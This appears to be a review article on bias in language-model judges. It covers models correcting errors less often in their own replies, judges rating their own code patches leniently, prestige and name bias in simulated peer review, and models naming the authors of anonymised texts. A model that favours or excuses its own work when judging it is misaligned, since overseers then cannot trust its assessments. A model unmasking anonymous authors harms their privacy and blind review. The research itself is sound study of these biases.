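Across 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that size, a model that corrects 80% of errors in a user's message would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply, even though it has the knowledge to correct many of the others.

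However, the two conditions differ in more than apparent authorship. When the error is in its own reply, the model is partway through a message and nobody has asked it to check anything, whereas when the error is in the user's message, the model is starting a new reply to someone who has just made a mistake. Tsui therefore limits the conclusion to conversational role and makes no claim about authorship.

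The effect was also much smaller for natural errors. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to detect many of the others wherever they appeared.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies. This is compatible with Khullar and colleagues' result on reasoning, because Tsui's models could fix an error while still working on the answer, whereas Khullar and colleagues' judges rated finished work.

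### Commitment, recognition or format

One explanation is that models are biased toward consistency with what they have already said. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden.

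Gemma did not simply copy the answer it was shown. On an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time. When they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, seeing the answer no longer made it less likely to change. It changed 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

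Two other papers are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) reports that models are more biased towards their earlier choices when they appear to be in control of the decision. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) finds that a model's stated confidence indicates its readiness to commit to an answer better than it indicates whether the answer is right.

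Models' apparent commitment to their earlier answers may only be a habit picked up in training. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in datasets of example answers used to train chat models. In the datasets for models without long reasoning, the typical answer contained none, so these models were trained on few examples of an assistant contradicting itself partway through a reply. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, and training one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections cut it by 76%.

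A second explanation is that the judge recognises its own text. In the code test, placing other models' patches in an assistant turn made little difference to most of their ratings, which suggests that the judge responded to something in its own patches. But recognition alone didn't make judges lenient either, since Khullar reports in the forum discussion that they barely favoured their own patches in a fresh conversation. The effect seems to have needed both the judge's own text and its placement in an assistant turn.

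That combination isn't always necessary. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions and asked how likely a given answer was to be correct. They tried all four options for each question, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers it judged. Placing the answer in the assistant's message instead of the user's still raised confidence by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked. Tsui's planted errors also came from outside the model.

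Text length might explain why these results differ. A single letter or a short sum contains almost no evidence of who wrote it, so nothing in it conflicts with its placement in the model's own turn. A patch by another model may differ enough from the model's own code to weaken the effect of that placement. No experiment has tested this explanation, and the studies also used different models and tasks.

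Having a wrong answer in view can also do harm, whoever wrote it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) finds that a faulty draft can influence the structure of a model's next attempt at an arithmetic puzzle even after the model has correctly identified the draft as wrong. This effect can't explain the drop in the code test, though, because the patch was in view in every format.

### Why a stated label seemed to matter less

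Judges scored sets of story ideas 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when told the work was their own, yet a stated author hardly changed the ratings of patches. The contrast is smaller than it looks. Patch ratings vary by up to half a point on a ten-point scale, which is about 5% of the range. The label's effect was 7% of the range for the story ideas and 2% for the research proposals in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, and an effect of 2% could easily go unnoticed amid the variation in patch ratings.

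The task may explain some of the remaining difference, since a patch is easier to check than the originality of a story idea. But implicit attribution still affected judges when they could check the code, so the task can't be the whole explanation.

A stated label may also be less convincing than the text's position in the conversation. A user who writes "you wrote this" is making a claim that the conversation doesn't confirm, whereas a message in the assistant's turn looks like a record of what the model did. Still, a statement that contradicts this record can have a large effect, as when Kumaran and colleagues' label removed an existing bias. Khullar and colleagues' labels failed to create one. To compare the two cues, researchers would need to vary the stated author and the position independently, using the same judges for both patches and stories.

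### Starting a fresh conversation

The obvious remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation and ask for a judgment there. The top row of Khullar and colleagues' results is the best evidence for this, because the same judge separated working from broken patches almost perfectly in that format. Developers may prefer a follow-up question because it is simpler and can reuse computation from the original conversation. They may also miss the problem if they test the judge only on other models' work, where the AUROC was 0.99 in every format reported.

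Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking how confident the model is in it. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 10 to 26 percentage points. But three-quarters of the answers in their test were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have narrowed the gap. The result doesn't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

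*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) directly tested reviews in fresh conversations and found little benefit over a single review in the original one. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of its own code and writing, each with five planted errors. The F1 score combines the share of errors the reviewer found with the share of its reports that were right.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 28.6% |
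| Original conversation, first review | 27.1% |
| Original conversation, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh review was significantly better than a second review in the original conversation, but not significantly better than a first review there (*p* = 0.26). Song excluded one of the three runs of first reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. Including that run would have made the difference significant, so the result depends on whether its doubtful records are counted. The experiment may also have understated the benefit of a fresh review, because the errors were planted rather than made by the model itself.

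A fresh conversation doesn't give the judge new knowledge. If a model wrote a broken patch because it misunderstood the problem, it may misunderstand the problem again when it reviews the patch. Models can also judge their own answers too harshly. According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that check and revise their own answers tend to spoil correct answers more often than they repair wrong ones, partly because they wrongly reject good answers.

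A different model may catch errors that the first one misses. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song compared pairs of reviews written in fresh conversations. Two Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two models.

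## Research papers and student essays

When a language model reviews a paper, the first page may name the author and a university. Those names are source labels, and researchers were testing how they influence human reviewers decades before anyone asked a language model for a review.

### Two tests of human reviewers

In *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted 12 articles from prestigious American psychology departments, each to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. They replaced the authors' names and universities with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". The journals recognized three of the resubmissions and rejected eight of the other nine, often for "serious methodological flaws".

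The study had no control group of articles resubmitted under prestigious names, so it can't show that the new names caused the rejections. These journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If each of the nine articles had an 80% chance of rejection whoever wrote it, at least eight would be rejected about 44% of the time. According to *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*, Peters and Ceci also made minor changes to the titles, abstracts and introductions, so the texts weren't quite identical.

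In 2017, WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, showed authors' names to two of each paper's four reviewers and hid them from the other two. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, estimate that seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.58 for papers from top universities, 1.63 for papers by famous authors and 2.10 for papers from top companies. A multiplier of 1.58 raises a 50% chance of a positive recommendation to 61%.

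Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, object to the WSDM study's statistical test. It used the blind reviewers' average score to measure a paper's quality, but those reviewers agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.37). Suppose two papers get the same blind score and one comes from a top university. If top universities produce better papers on average, that paper is probably better than its score indicates, and other reviewers will tend to prefer it even if they ignore the name. In simulations, problems like this could make the test produce false findings of bias at least half the time, instead of the intended 5%. Stelmakh and colleagues don't claim that the WSDM reviewers were unbiased. A later field experiment on 530 conference submissions, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, also found that reviewers who saw the names favoured more senior coauthors.

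Experiments on models avoid both problems, because a model can review the same paper thousands of times under different names without remembering it.

### Ten papers under 40 names

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one model, GPT-4o-mini, on ten articles from *PNAS*, a general science journal. They replaced the real authors with 40 invented names that signalled gender and ethnicity. They paired each name with each of four universities: Harvard, Stanford, and two much less prestigious ones in the same states, Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus. The model judged each combination of article, name and university 50 times, which gave 80,000 evaluations, plus 500 in a blind condition.

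Every evaluation used five separate prompts. As an editor, the model scored the paper's quality from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As a specialist reviewer, it read some recent abstracts from the field, then gave its own quality score, wrote comments and decided whether to recommend rejection.

Naming an author raised the editor's scores by 1.3% and the reviewer's by 1.0%. It also cut the rate at which the reviewer recommended rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the 6.7% average.

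These figures compare an anonymous author with a white man at Harvard or Stanford, because the analysis estimates the effects of other attributes separately. The same estimates imply that a white man at a less prestigious university also did slightly better than an anonymous author, by 0.3% on the editor's score and 1.2 points on rejection. Howell and colleagues call the effect of low prestige a penalty, but on these figures it is a smaller bonus than the one for high prestige.

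The size of the drop in rejections is also less certain than the published standard error of 0.35 points implies. That figure reflects variation between author names, and it treats all the blind runs as a single name. The 500 blind runs produced 41 rejections. Depending on how those rejections were spread across the papers, chance alone would give the blind rate a standard error of roughly 0.5 to 1.1 points. At the upper end of that range, the drop would not be statistically significant.

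### Which effects survived correction

The comparison between universities is more reliable, because each side has 40,000 evaluations. The table shows the effect of replacing a high-prestige university with a low-prestige one. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Outcome | Physical sciences (4 papers) | Biological sciences (3 papers) | Social sciences (3 papers) |
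|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's quality score | −0.5%* | −1.1%* | −1.7%* |
| Reviewer's quality score | −0.5%* | −1.1% | −0.1% |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | 0.0 points | +1.6 points | 0.0 points |

The correction is needed because Howell and colleagues ran 65 tests on the three fields. If no real effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 96%. The Holm method multiplies the smallest *p*-value by 65, the next smallest by 64 and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. The reviewer's 1.1% drop in biology had the seventh-smallest *p*-value, 0.00098. Multiplying it by 59 gives 0.058, which is just above the 0.05 cutoff.

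The model playing editor reliably scored papers lower in all three fields when they were attributed to a low-prestige university, but the model playing reviewer did so only in the physical sciences. The effects are small. The editor's average score was 82 out of 100, so a 1% difference is less than one mark.

Across all fields, a low-prestige university raised recommendations to reject by 0.5 points (*p* = 0.045 before any correction). Nearly all of this comes from the three biology papers, since a 1.6-point increase on three tenths of the evaluations adds 0.48 points overall. The editor's rejections are even less informative, because they made up only 10% of decisions, were all in biology, and hardly varied with the author. This suggests that the model rejected one paper almost every time and the others almost never, leaving few decisions that a label could change.

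Gender and ethnicity changed average quality scores by at most 0.3%. Within the social sciences, two small effects remained significant after correction. The editor scored women's papers 0.5% lower, and the reviewer scored Black authors' papers 0.2% lower. The effect of gender also depended on university prestige. The rate of recommendations to reject was 0.6 points higher for women than for men at low-prestige universities and 1.0 points lower at high-prestige ones. The 1.6-point difference between these two gaps remained significant after correction, though neither gap did on its own.

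### What the simulation leaves out

All ten papers had already passed peer review at a selective journal. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for weaker, borderline papers, which is plausible, but they didn't test any. Every paper had a single author, although most research now comes from teams. The simulated editor never read the reviewer's report, and nobody made a final decision. No human reviewers judged the same papers, so we can't tell from this study whether using the model would add to existing bias or reduce it.

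The exact instructions are unclear too. In the published prompt, the reviewer's recommendation is either 1 or 0, but the paper describes answers such as "Minor Revision".

Howell and colleagues argue that prestige carried no information in their experiment because the text was always the same. But the model had no information showing that the universities were assigned at random, so giving the label some weight could have been reasonable, as with the health answers. The experiment doesn't show how much weight would have been justified.

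To look for the source of the effect, the researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, generate 8,000 CVs for the same names and universities. In these CVs, 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women had tenure, compared with 53.7% and 40.8% nationally. Tenure was also far more common in the CVs from prestigious universities, although in reality it is more common at less research-intensive ones. The CVs reflect crude stereotypes, but a different model generated them, so they are only indirect evidence about GPT-4o-mini's reviews.

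### Famous economists

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample, with 330 economics papers from 110 journals of widely varying rank. Four models rated each paper's suitability for a leading journal from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). Each paper appeared once blind (without author details), 20 times under different names and six times under different universities. The table gives the change from the blind score.

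| Label | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous male economists | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Famous female economists | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Invented male names | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Invented female names | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| University of Cape Town | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
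| Chulalongkorn University | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

For three of the models, a famous author's name raised a paper's score more than a famous university did. GPT scored papers 0.39 points higher when they were attributed to famous men, which is more than the 0.30-point gap between papers in the top 25 journals and those in journals ranked 51st to 75th. Famous names did not affect Claude's scores, but it still scored papers higher when they were attributed to MIT and lower when they were attributed to Chulalongkorn University in Thailand.

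Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe the gap between famous men and famous women as a penalty for women. The results for invented names don't support a general penalty, since three of the four models scored invented women very slightly higher than invented men. The gap may instead exist because the models are less familiar with the five famous women than with the five famous men. They also write that invented names made no significant difference, but their table shows significant gains for GPT. Those gains are consistent with *Prestige over merit*, where GPT-4o-mini gave a small bonus to any named author.

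People can react far more strongly than models to an author's name. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment by Huber and colleagues, who sent one finance manuscript to potential reviewers and varied the author name shown. Reviewers recommended rejection 22.6% of the time when they saw a Nobel laureate's name, 48.2% when they saw no name and 65.4% when they saw a little-known researcher's name. The comparison is loose because this manuscript was an unpublished working paper, while the models read published articles.

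### University names on machine learning papers

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference that had accepted half of them. Each paper appeared under eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, with a male and a female name for each university. The researchers compared every rating under a highly ranked university with every rating under a lower-ranked one. These are the results for five of the models on the accepted papers.

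| Model | Highly ranked university scored higher | Lower-ranked university scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities. GPT-4o mini favoured prestigious universities in all three of these studies, so the studies partly repeat a test of one model, though on different papers.

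Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated "soft" ratings from the probabilities the model gave to each mark. For example, a 60% probability of a 6 and a 40% probability of a 7 give a soft rating of 6.4. Under soft ratings, the highly ranked universities' share of wins with Ministral rose from 4.3% to 68.6%, which the researchers interpret as a bias that training has masked.

Most of that rise comes from breaking ties. The lower-ranked universities' share also rose, from 1.5% to 26.6%. Excluding ties, the highly ranked universities won 74% of comparisons under the ordinary ratings and 72% under the soft ratings, so the preference was no more one-sided than before. A win can also be as small as 0.01 points. The soft ratings still show that the preference affected many papers whose final marks didn't change.

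The university label had a modest effect on decisions. Of the 126 papers the conference rejected, QwQ would have accepted 27 (21.4%) when they were labeled with highly ranked universities and 22 (17.5%) when they were labeled with lower-ranked ones. Of the papers the conference accepted, QwQ would have rejected 4 and 10 respectively. Most of QwQ's disagreements with the conference therefore had nothing to do with the university.

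The direction of gender effects varied between models. An author's publication record mattered more. For QwQ, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small, a profile with 100 publications in leading venues beat one with none in more than 40% of comparisons and rarely lost to it.

Some reviews mentioned the university openly. One included the reason "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign", while Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". DeepSeek-R1 usually mentioned affiliations without judging them. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often reviews acknowledged the affiliation, but judges in other experiments hardly ever mentioned human or AI labels.

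### When models favour the poorer country

Models don't favour high status in every academic task. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV with only one of two requesters. One requester was from the Global North and the other from the Global South, across 2,560 pairs of countries.

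GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured requesters from the Global South. This preference was strong when the requester's country was poor, and weak or absent when the two countries had equal incomes. Two small models, Gemma 3n E2B and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured requesters from the Global North regardless of income. When the requesters differed in academic status, most models chose PhD candidates over tenured professors.

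This doesn't contradict the peer-review results, because the models weren't judging anyone's work. Need is a sensible reason to share an article with someone, but not to give their paper a higher mark. The preferences also appeared only when the model had to refuse somebody. In a pilot study, every model granted every request when it saw them one at a time.

### Abstracts and essays

An abstract gives a model less to evaluate than a full paper does, so the author's name might have more influence. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had four models score abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. For 500 abstracts, they added an invented CV for the first author, either strong or weak. For another 1,000, they named a famous researcher as the first author. They report that weak CVs lowered scores more consistently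 than strong CVs or famous names raised them.

Many abstracts already had top marks and couldn't score higher, so Sajeva and Merialdo looked for gains only among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and for losses only among the highest-scoring tenth. This makes the results vulnerable to regression to the mean. An abstract can land in the bottom tenth partly because of a quirk in how the model responded to that exact prompt. Any change to the prompt may remove the quirk, and the score will then tend to rise even if the author's identity has no effect. Scores in the top tenth will tend to fall for the same reason. The researchers ran each prompt twice and got identical results, but this doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because a quirk can recur each time the same prompt is run.

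Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lowest scores didn't rise significantly when the researchers added a strong CV, so adding a CV doesn't seem to change its scores much by itself. This makes it more believable that weak CVs lowered its scores, though adding an irrelevant text of the same length would have been a better control.

Scoring an abstract also differs from screening it for a systematic review, which means deciding whether the study fits the review's topic. An author's reputation is less obviously relevant to that decision, and the experiment didn't test screening.

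None of these experiments changed the name on a student's essay. Sajeva and Merialdo describe a group of essay-scoring studies that recommend models as more objective than human markers without considering whether the models might also be biased. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of text. A pupil's name can signal gender or ethnicity but seldom fame, and in *Prestige over merit* signals of gender and ethnicity changed average scores by at most 0.3%. Popov changed only a document's filename, which moved marks for writing by up to 0.2 points out of ten on average, but these tests compared people with AI models rather than one pupil with another. Both results suggest small effects on essays. However, if a marker also sees a pupil's school or previous grades, that information is closer to an author's publication record, which had larger effects on paper reviews.

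### How a shift in scores changes decisions

A small average shift in scores can still change which papers pass. Suppose papers' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the pass mark equals the average score. If a favourable label then adds 0.43 points to every paper, as much as the self-label added to sets of story ideas, about 11% of papers go from failing to passing. These are the papers that would otherwise have missed the pass mark by 0.43 points (0.29 standard deviations) or less.

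The effect depends on where the pass mark is:

| Papers that pass without the label | Papers that pass with the label | Results that change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 11% |
| 20% | 29% | 9% |
| 5% | 8.7% | 3.7% |

With a stricter pass mark, the label changes fewer results but gives the favoured authors a larger relative advantage. In the last row, it increases their chance of passing by nearly three quarters.

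Many conferences have a limited number of places, so when a favourable label gets one paper accepted, another is rejected. If half the papers have the favourable label and the conference accepts the top 20% overall, it will accept about 24% of the papers with the label and 16% of those without it.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how many pass/fail results the measured effects would change if the pass mark were the average score. The low-prestige label in *Prestige over merit* lowered the editor's score by about 0.8 marks, with a standard deviation of 10.4, which would change about 3% of results. The self-label's effect on research proposals, 0.20 points, would change about 5% if the standard deviation were again 1.5. GPT-4o mini's 0.39-point difference for famous male economists, with a standard deviation of 0.58, would change about 25%. The 25% is probably too high, because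 0.58 is the standard deviation of averages of three ratings, and single ratings vary more.

Real marks are also usually whole numbers, so a small change in a model's assessment leaves most marks unchanged and moves a few by a full point. This is why *Justice in Judgment* found so many ties. When only a few marks are in use, the exact position of the pass mark can matter more than the average shift.

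### Whether model reviewers see the names

Macharla Vasu and colleagues report that three large AI conferences, ICLR, AAAI and ICML, use models in reviewing or permit reviewers to use them. At AAAI's 2026 meeting, the model wrote a separate review without a score. At ICLR 2025, according to Howell and colleagues, a model gave reviewers feedback on their own reviews, and 27% of them made changes. Neither use gives the model a direct vote on the paper, so a label could affect the decision only through how people respond to the model's comments.

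Reviewers' informal use of language models is harder to see. Howell and colleagues cite an estimate that models may have substantially modified up to about 17% of the sentences in reviews at leading computer science conferences.

Whether the model receives an author's name depends largely on the venue's rules for human reviewers. Under double-blind review, the paper arrives without names, so a reviewer who gives it to a model doesn't pass them on. WSDM has reviewed papers this way since 2018. Under single-blind review, the reviewer knows who the authors are, and a reviewer who uploads the manuscript to a chatbot will usually upload their names and universities with it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that most economics journals use single-blind review, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues give IEEE's engineering journals as another example.

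## What hiding the author's name can and cannot do

Hiding the source label completely removes its direct effect on a judge's score, and it takes almost no effort. If a journal deletes the university from the first page, for example, the score can no longer rise because of "Harvard" or fall because of "Bridgewater State."

Hiding the author's name leaves other clues to who wrote the text. Some are easy to overlook, such as a filename, an acknowledgement or the phrase "in our earlier work". Others, such as the topic, argument and style, are part of what the judge has to assess. Human reviewers pick up on these clues too, and Howell and colleagues note that they often recognise senior authors of anonymised papers. Still, in a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, which Howell and colleagues cite, hiding names significantly lowered acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions.

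### Naming the author of an unsigned text

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested how much current models can infer about a text's author. Each prompt contained a single text and a request to judge who wrote it. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. They had to list clues with quotations from the text, weigh the clues and then answer. When the question was which person wrote the text, the prompt added "Give your best answer even when you are unsure".

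In the first test, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 36,427 documents, including student essays and peer reviews. They were right about 94% to 95% of the time. Gemini wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts by people as AI-written. On human writing that an AI had polished, the models were right only 81% to 83% of the time.

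GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored only 55% on a smaller sample, little better than guessing. Removing a "human" or "AI" label therefore hid the text's source more effectively from the older models used as judges in many label-swap experiments than it would from a current model.

In the second test, Opus 5.5 had to name the company whose model had written an AI text. It was right for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of texts from eight other companies. It attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, so its answer "Claude" is less reliable than the 98% suggests. It also rarely identified the exact model. A judge may therefore recognise its own company's style but be unable to tell its own texts from those of the company's other models.

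For the third test, Desai and colleagues used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people had written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public, so the models can't have memorised who wrote them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, or 50.1% if the name had to match exactly. Opus 5.5 named the right reviewer for 48.8%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%.

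Fable also named at least one author of 46% of recent papers on language processing, not counting papers that a detector had flagged as AI-written.

### Who is easy to identify

Accuracy depends heavily on the author and the text. The table gives Fable's results.

| Comparison | Less favourable case | More favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| ICML reviewers the model said it didn't know, or knew well | 0% | 76% |
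| Reddit users with no recent posts in a forum, or more than 500 in a year | 2% | 69% |
| Stories under 500 words, or over 4,000 | 14% | 43% |
| Public reviews without or with a citation of the reviewer's own work | 17% | 80% |
| Low or maximum reasoning effort, for Reddit users the model knew slightly | 8% | about 40% |

The researchers measured familiarity by giving the model only a person's name and asking how well it knew them. The model's answer predicted success better than the person's number of posts or publications did.

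Hiding names should therefore protect a typical pupil much better than a well-known professor. A pupil with no published writing gives the model nothing to recognise, and Opus 5.5 identified none of the 91 stories by authors it didn't know. But the model could still infer that an AI wrote an essay, and an essay's content may reveal something about the pupil's background.

A journal can remove the names from a paper but not its subject, which provides much of the information about who wrote it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords describing each of 34 papers and asked for two researchers who work on that problem. One of the two was an author of the paper in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract, the figure rose to 53%. When the model read the full text and had to name the author, it was right for 76% of the papers.

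Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether a paper's author can be identified from its title and abstract alone. Qwen2.5-72B picked the true author from five candidates 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. Twenty graduate researchers were right 11% of the time, which is worse than chance, so they are a poor baseline.

Even that advantage may depend on the other candidates being easy to rule out. In a harder version, the other four candidates for an abstract's author worked on more closely related topics. Gloire and Mitra took the smallest group of candidates to whom the model gave at least half the total probability. This group averaged 2.78 people and included the true author about 51% of the time, no better than the 56% expected from a random group of that size.

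### Recognising an author while grading

These results show what models can do when asked to name an author. They don't show that a judge model guesses the author while grading, or that such a guess affects the grade. Desai and colleagues asked models only to name authors, not to grade the texts. A grading prompt directs the model to the rubric and includes no question about who wrote the text.

The results on reasoning effort suggest that some authors are more likely than others to be recognised when their names are hidden. Fable correctly named the Reddit users most familiar to it 88% of the time even at low effort, so a model judging a text might recognise a famous author without trying to. Fable needed a lot of reasoning to name users who were only slightly familiar to it, and a judge has no obvious reason to do that reasoning.

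Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, provides some evidence that a model can recognise a text without a label. DeepSeek R1 rated 30 unlabelled texts, from the openings of famous novels to anonymous forum posts, and Moëll read the reasoning it wrote before each rating. The model identified the author or work in six cases: four of the five literary passages, two of the five pieces of well-known journalism, and none of the other 20 texts. The task may have encouraged this, because the model also had to sort the texts into levels of quality, and in one case it considered whether a passage was "Nobel-level".

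The four literary passages that the model recognised averaged 9.5 out of 10. The fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, which it did not recognise, scored 8. The gap could reflect a bonus for famous authors or a preference for the writing in the other four passages.

To separate the two explanations, Moëll wrote five new passages in the style of the same authors, with different characters and settings. If the originals scored higher only because the model recognised them, equally good unfamiliar passages should score lower. Across five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8.

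The gap of 1.5 points can't be attributed to recognition, because a researcher's imitation of Virginia Woolf is probably worse than Woolf. Moëll acknowledges this problem. Individual results don't establish whether recognition affected the scores either. In the first run, the model gave the imitation of Toni Morrison a 9, the same score it gave the original, which it had recognised.

Moëll also deliberately made five famous passages worse. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered their scores by only 0.4 points on average, while combining every kind of damage lowered them by 5.6, so fame didn't guarantee a high score. But the damage may have made the passages harder to recognise, so this test doesn't separate recognition from quality either.

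Fame and quality are hard to separate because famous passages usually became famous partly for being good. A better test would compare unpublished work by well-known writers with work by unknown writers that human readers had rated equally highly without seeing the names. The judge would grade each text in one conversation and guess its author in another. If it gave higher marks to texts whose authors it could name, that would suggest recognition had raised the marks.

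### Disguising the author by rewording

If style gives the author away, rewording the text might hide them. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks (2023)* describes a 2009 study in which Brennan and Greenstadt asked 12 volunteers to hide their identity in a 500-word description of their neighbourhood. When choosing among two to five candidates, three computer methods had rarely fallen below 80% accuracy on the volunteers' ordinary writing, but they did no better than chance on the disguised texts.

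It is harder to hide an author's identity from current models, because they can use a text's content as well as its style. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make their authors less identifiable without changing the meaning. On private peer reviews, this cut the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon at identifying the author from about 41% to 15%. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. On 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, it named the right writer for 32 before the rewriting and for an average of 27.5 afterwards.

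Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether disguising who wrote an answer changes a judge's verdicts. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a reason for each answer. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's, without names and in both orders. The important cases were those where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right, because choosing its own answer was then a mistake.

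A separate model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows how often four of the judges then picked the correct answer over their own wrong one, and how often they recognised their own text.

| Judge | Correct answer chosen: before | After | Own text recognised: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
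| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Every judge improved, but three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. When Mahbub and Feng included cases in which the judge's own answer was correct, the swaps raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges and lowered it for three.

Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition. Other researchers have also proposed self-recognition as a cause of self-preference, but Mahbub and Feng's figures only partly support this explanation. Mistral improved most, although it hardly ever recognised its own text and its recognition rate fell by only about one point. In a similar test on code, restyling raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 23% to 55%, while its recognition rate stayed at about 14%.

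Two checks count against another possible explanation, that clumsy synonyms lowered the quality of the judge's own answer. Human raters found no difference in quality across 500 examples, and the swaps changed judges' verdicts much less when the answers came from two other models.

Mahbub and Feng also tried a more thorough disguise, having each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. This increased both self-recognition and the preference for wrong answers. The answers still disagreed about the question, and the judge could pick the one it rated correct. The paraphrasing may also have weakened the competitor's answer, because the human quality check seems to have covered only the synonym swaps. Rewording can't correct a judge that prefers a wrong answer because it rates that answer correct.

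Rewording has a more basic drawback for essays and stories, because the wording is part of what the judge is grading. An essay reworded to hide its author is no longer quite the pupil's work.

### Comparing the remedies

Few experiments have tested remedies directly on source labels. Most of the evidence comes from related biases.

| Remedy | Evidence with source labels | Evidence from related biases |
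|---|---|---|
| Withhold the label | Blind conditions | A trial of human peer review |
| Score under both labels and average | No direct test, but existing results allow a calculation | None |
| Use a fixed rubric | Labels still changed scores | Tested on self-preference |
| Tell the judge to ignore the source | No direct test | Tested on invented citations |
| Use several judges | No direct test, but judges often share a bias | Tested on self-preference |

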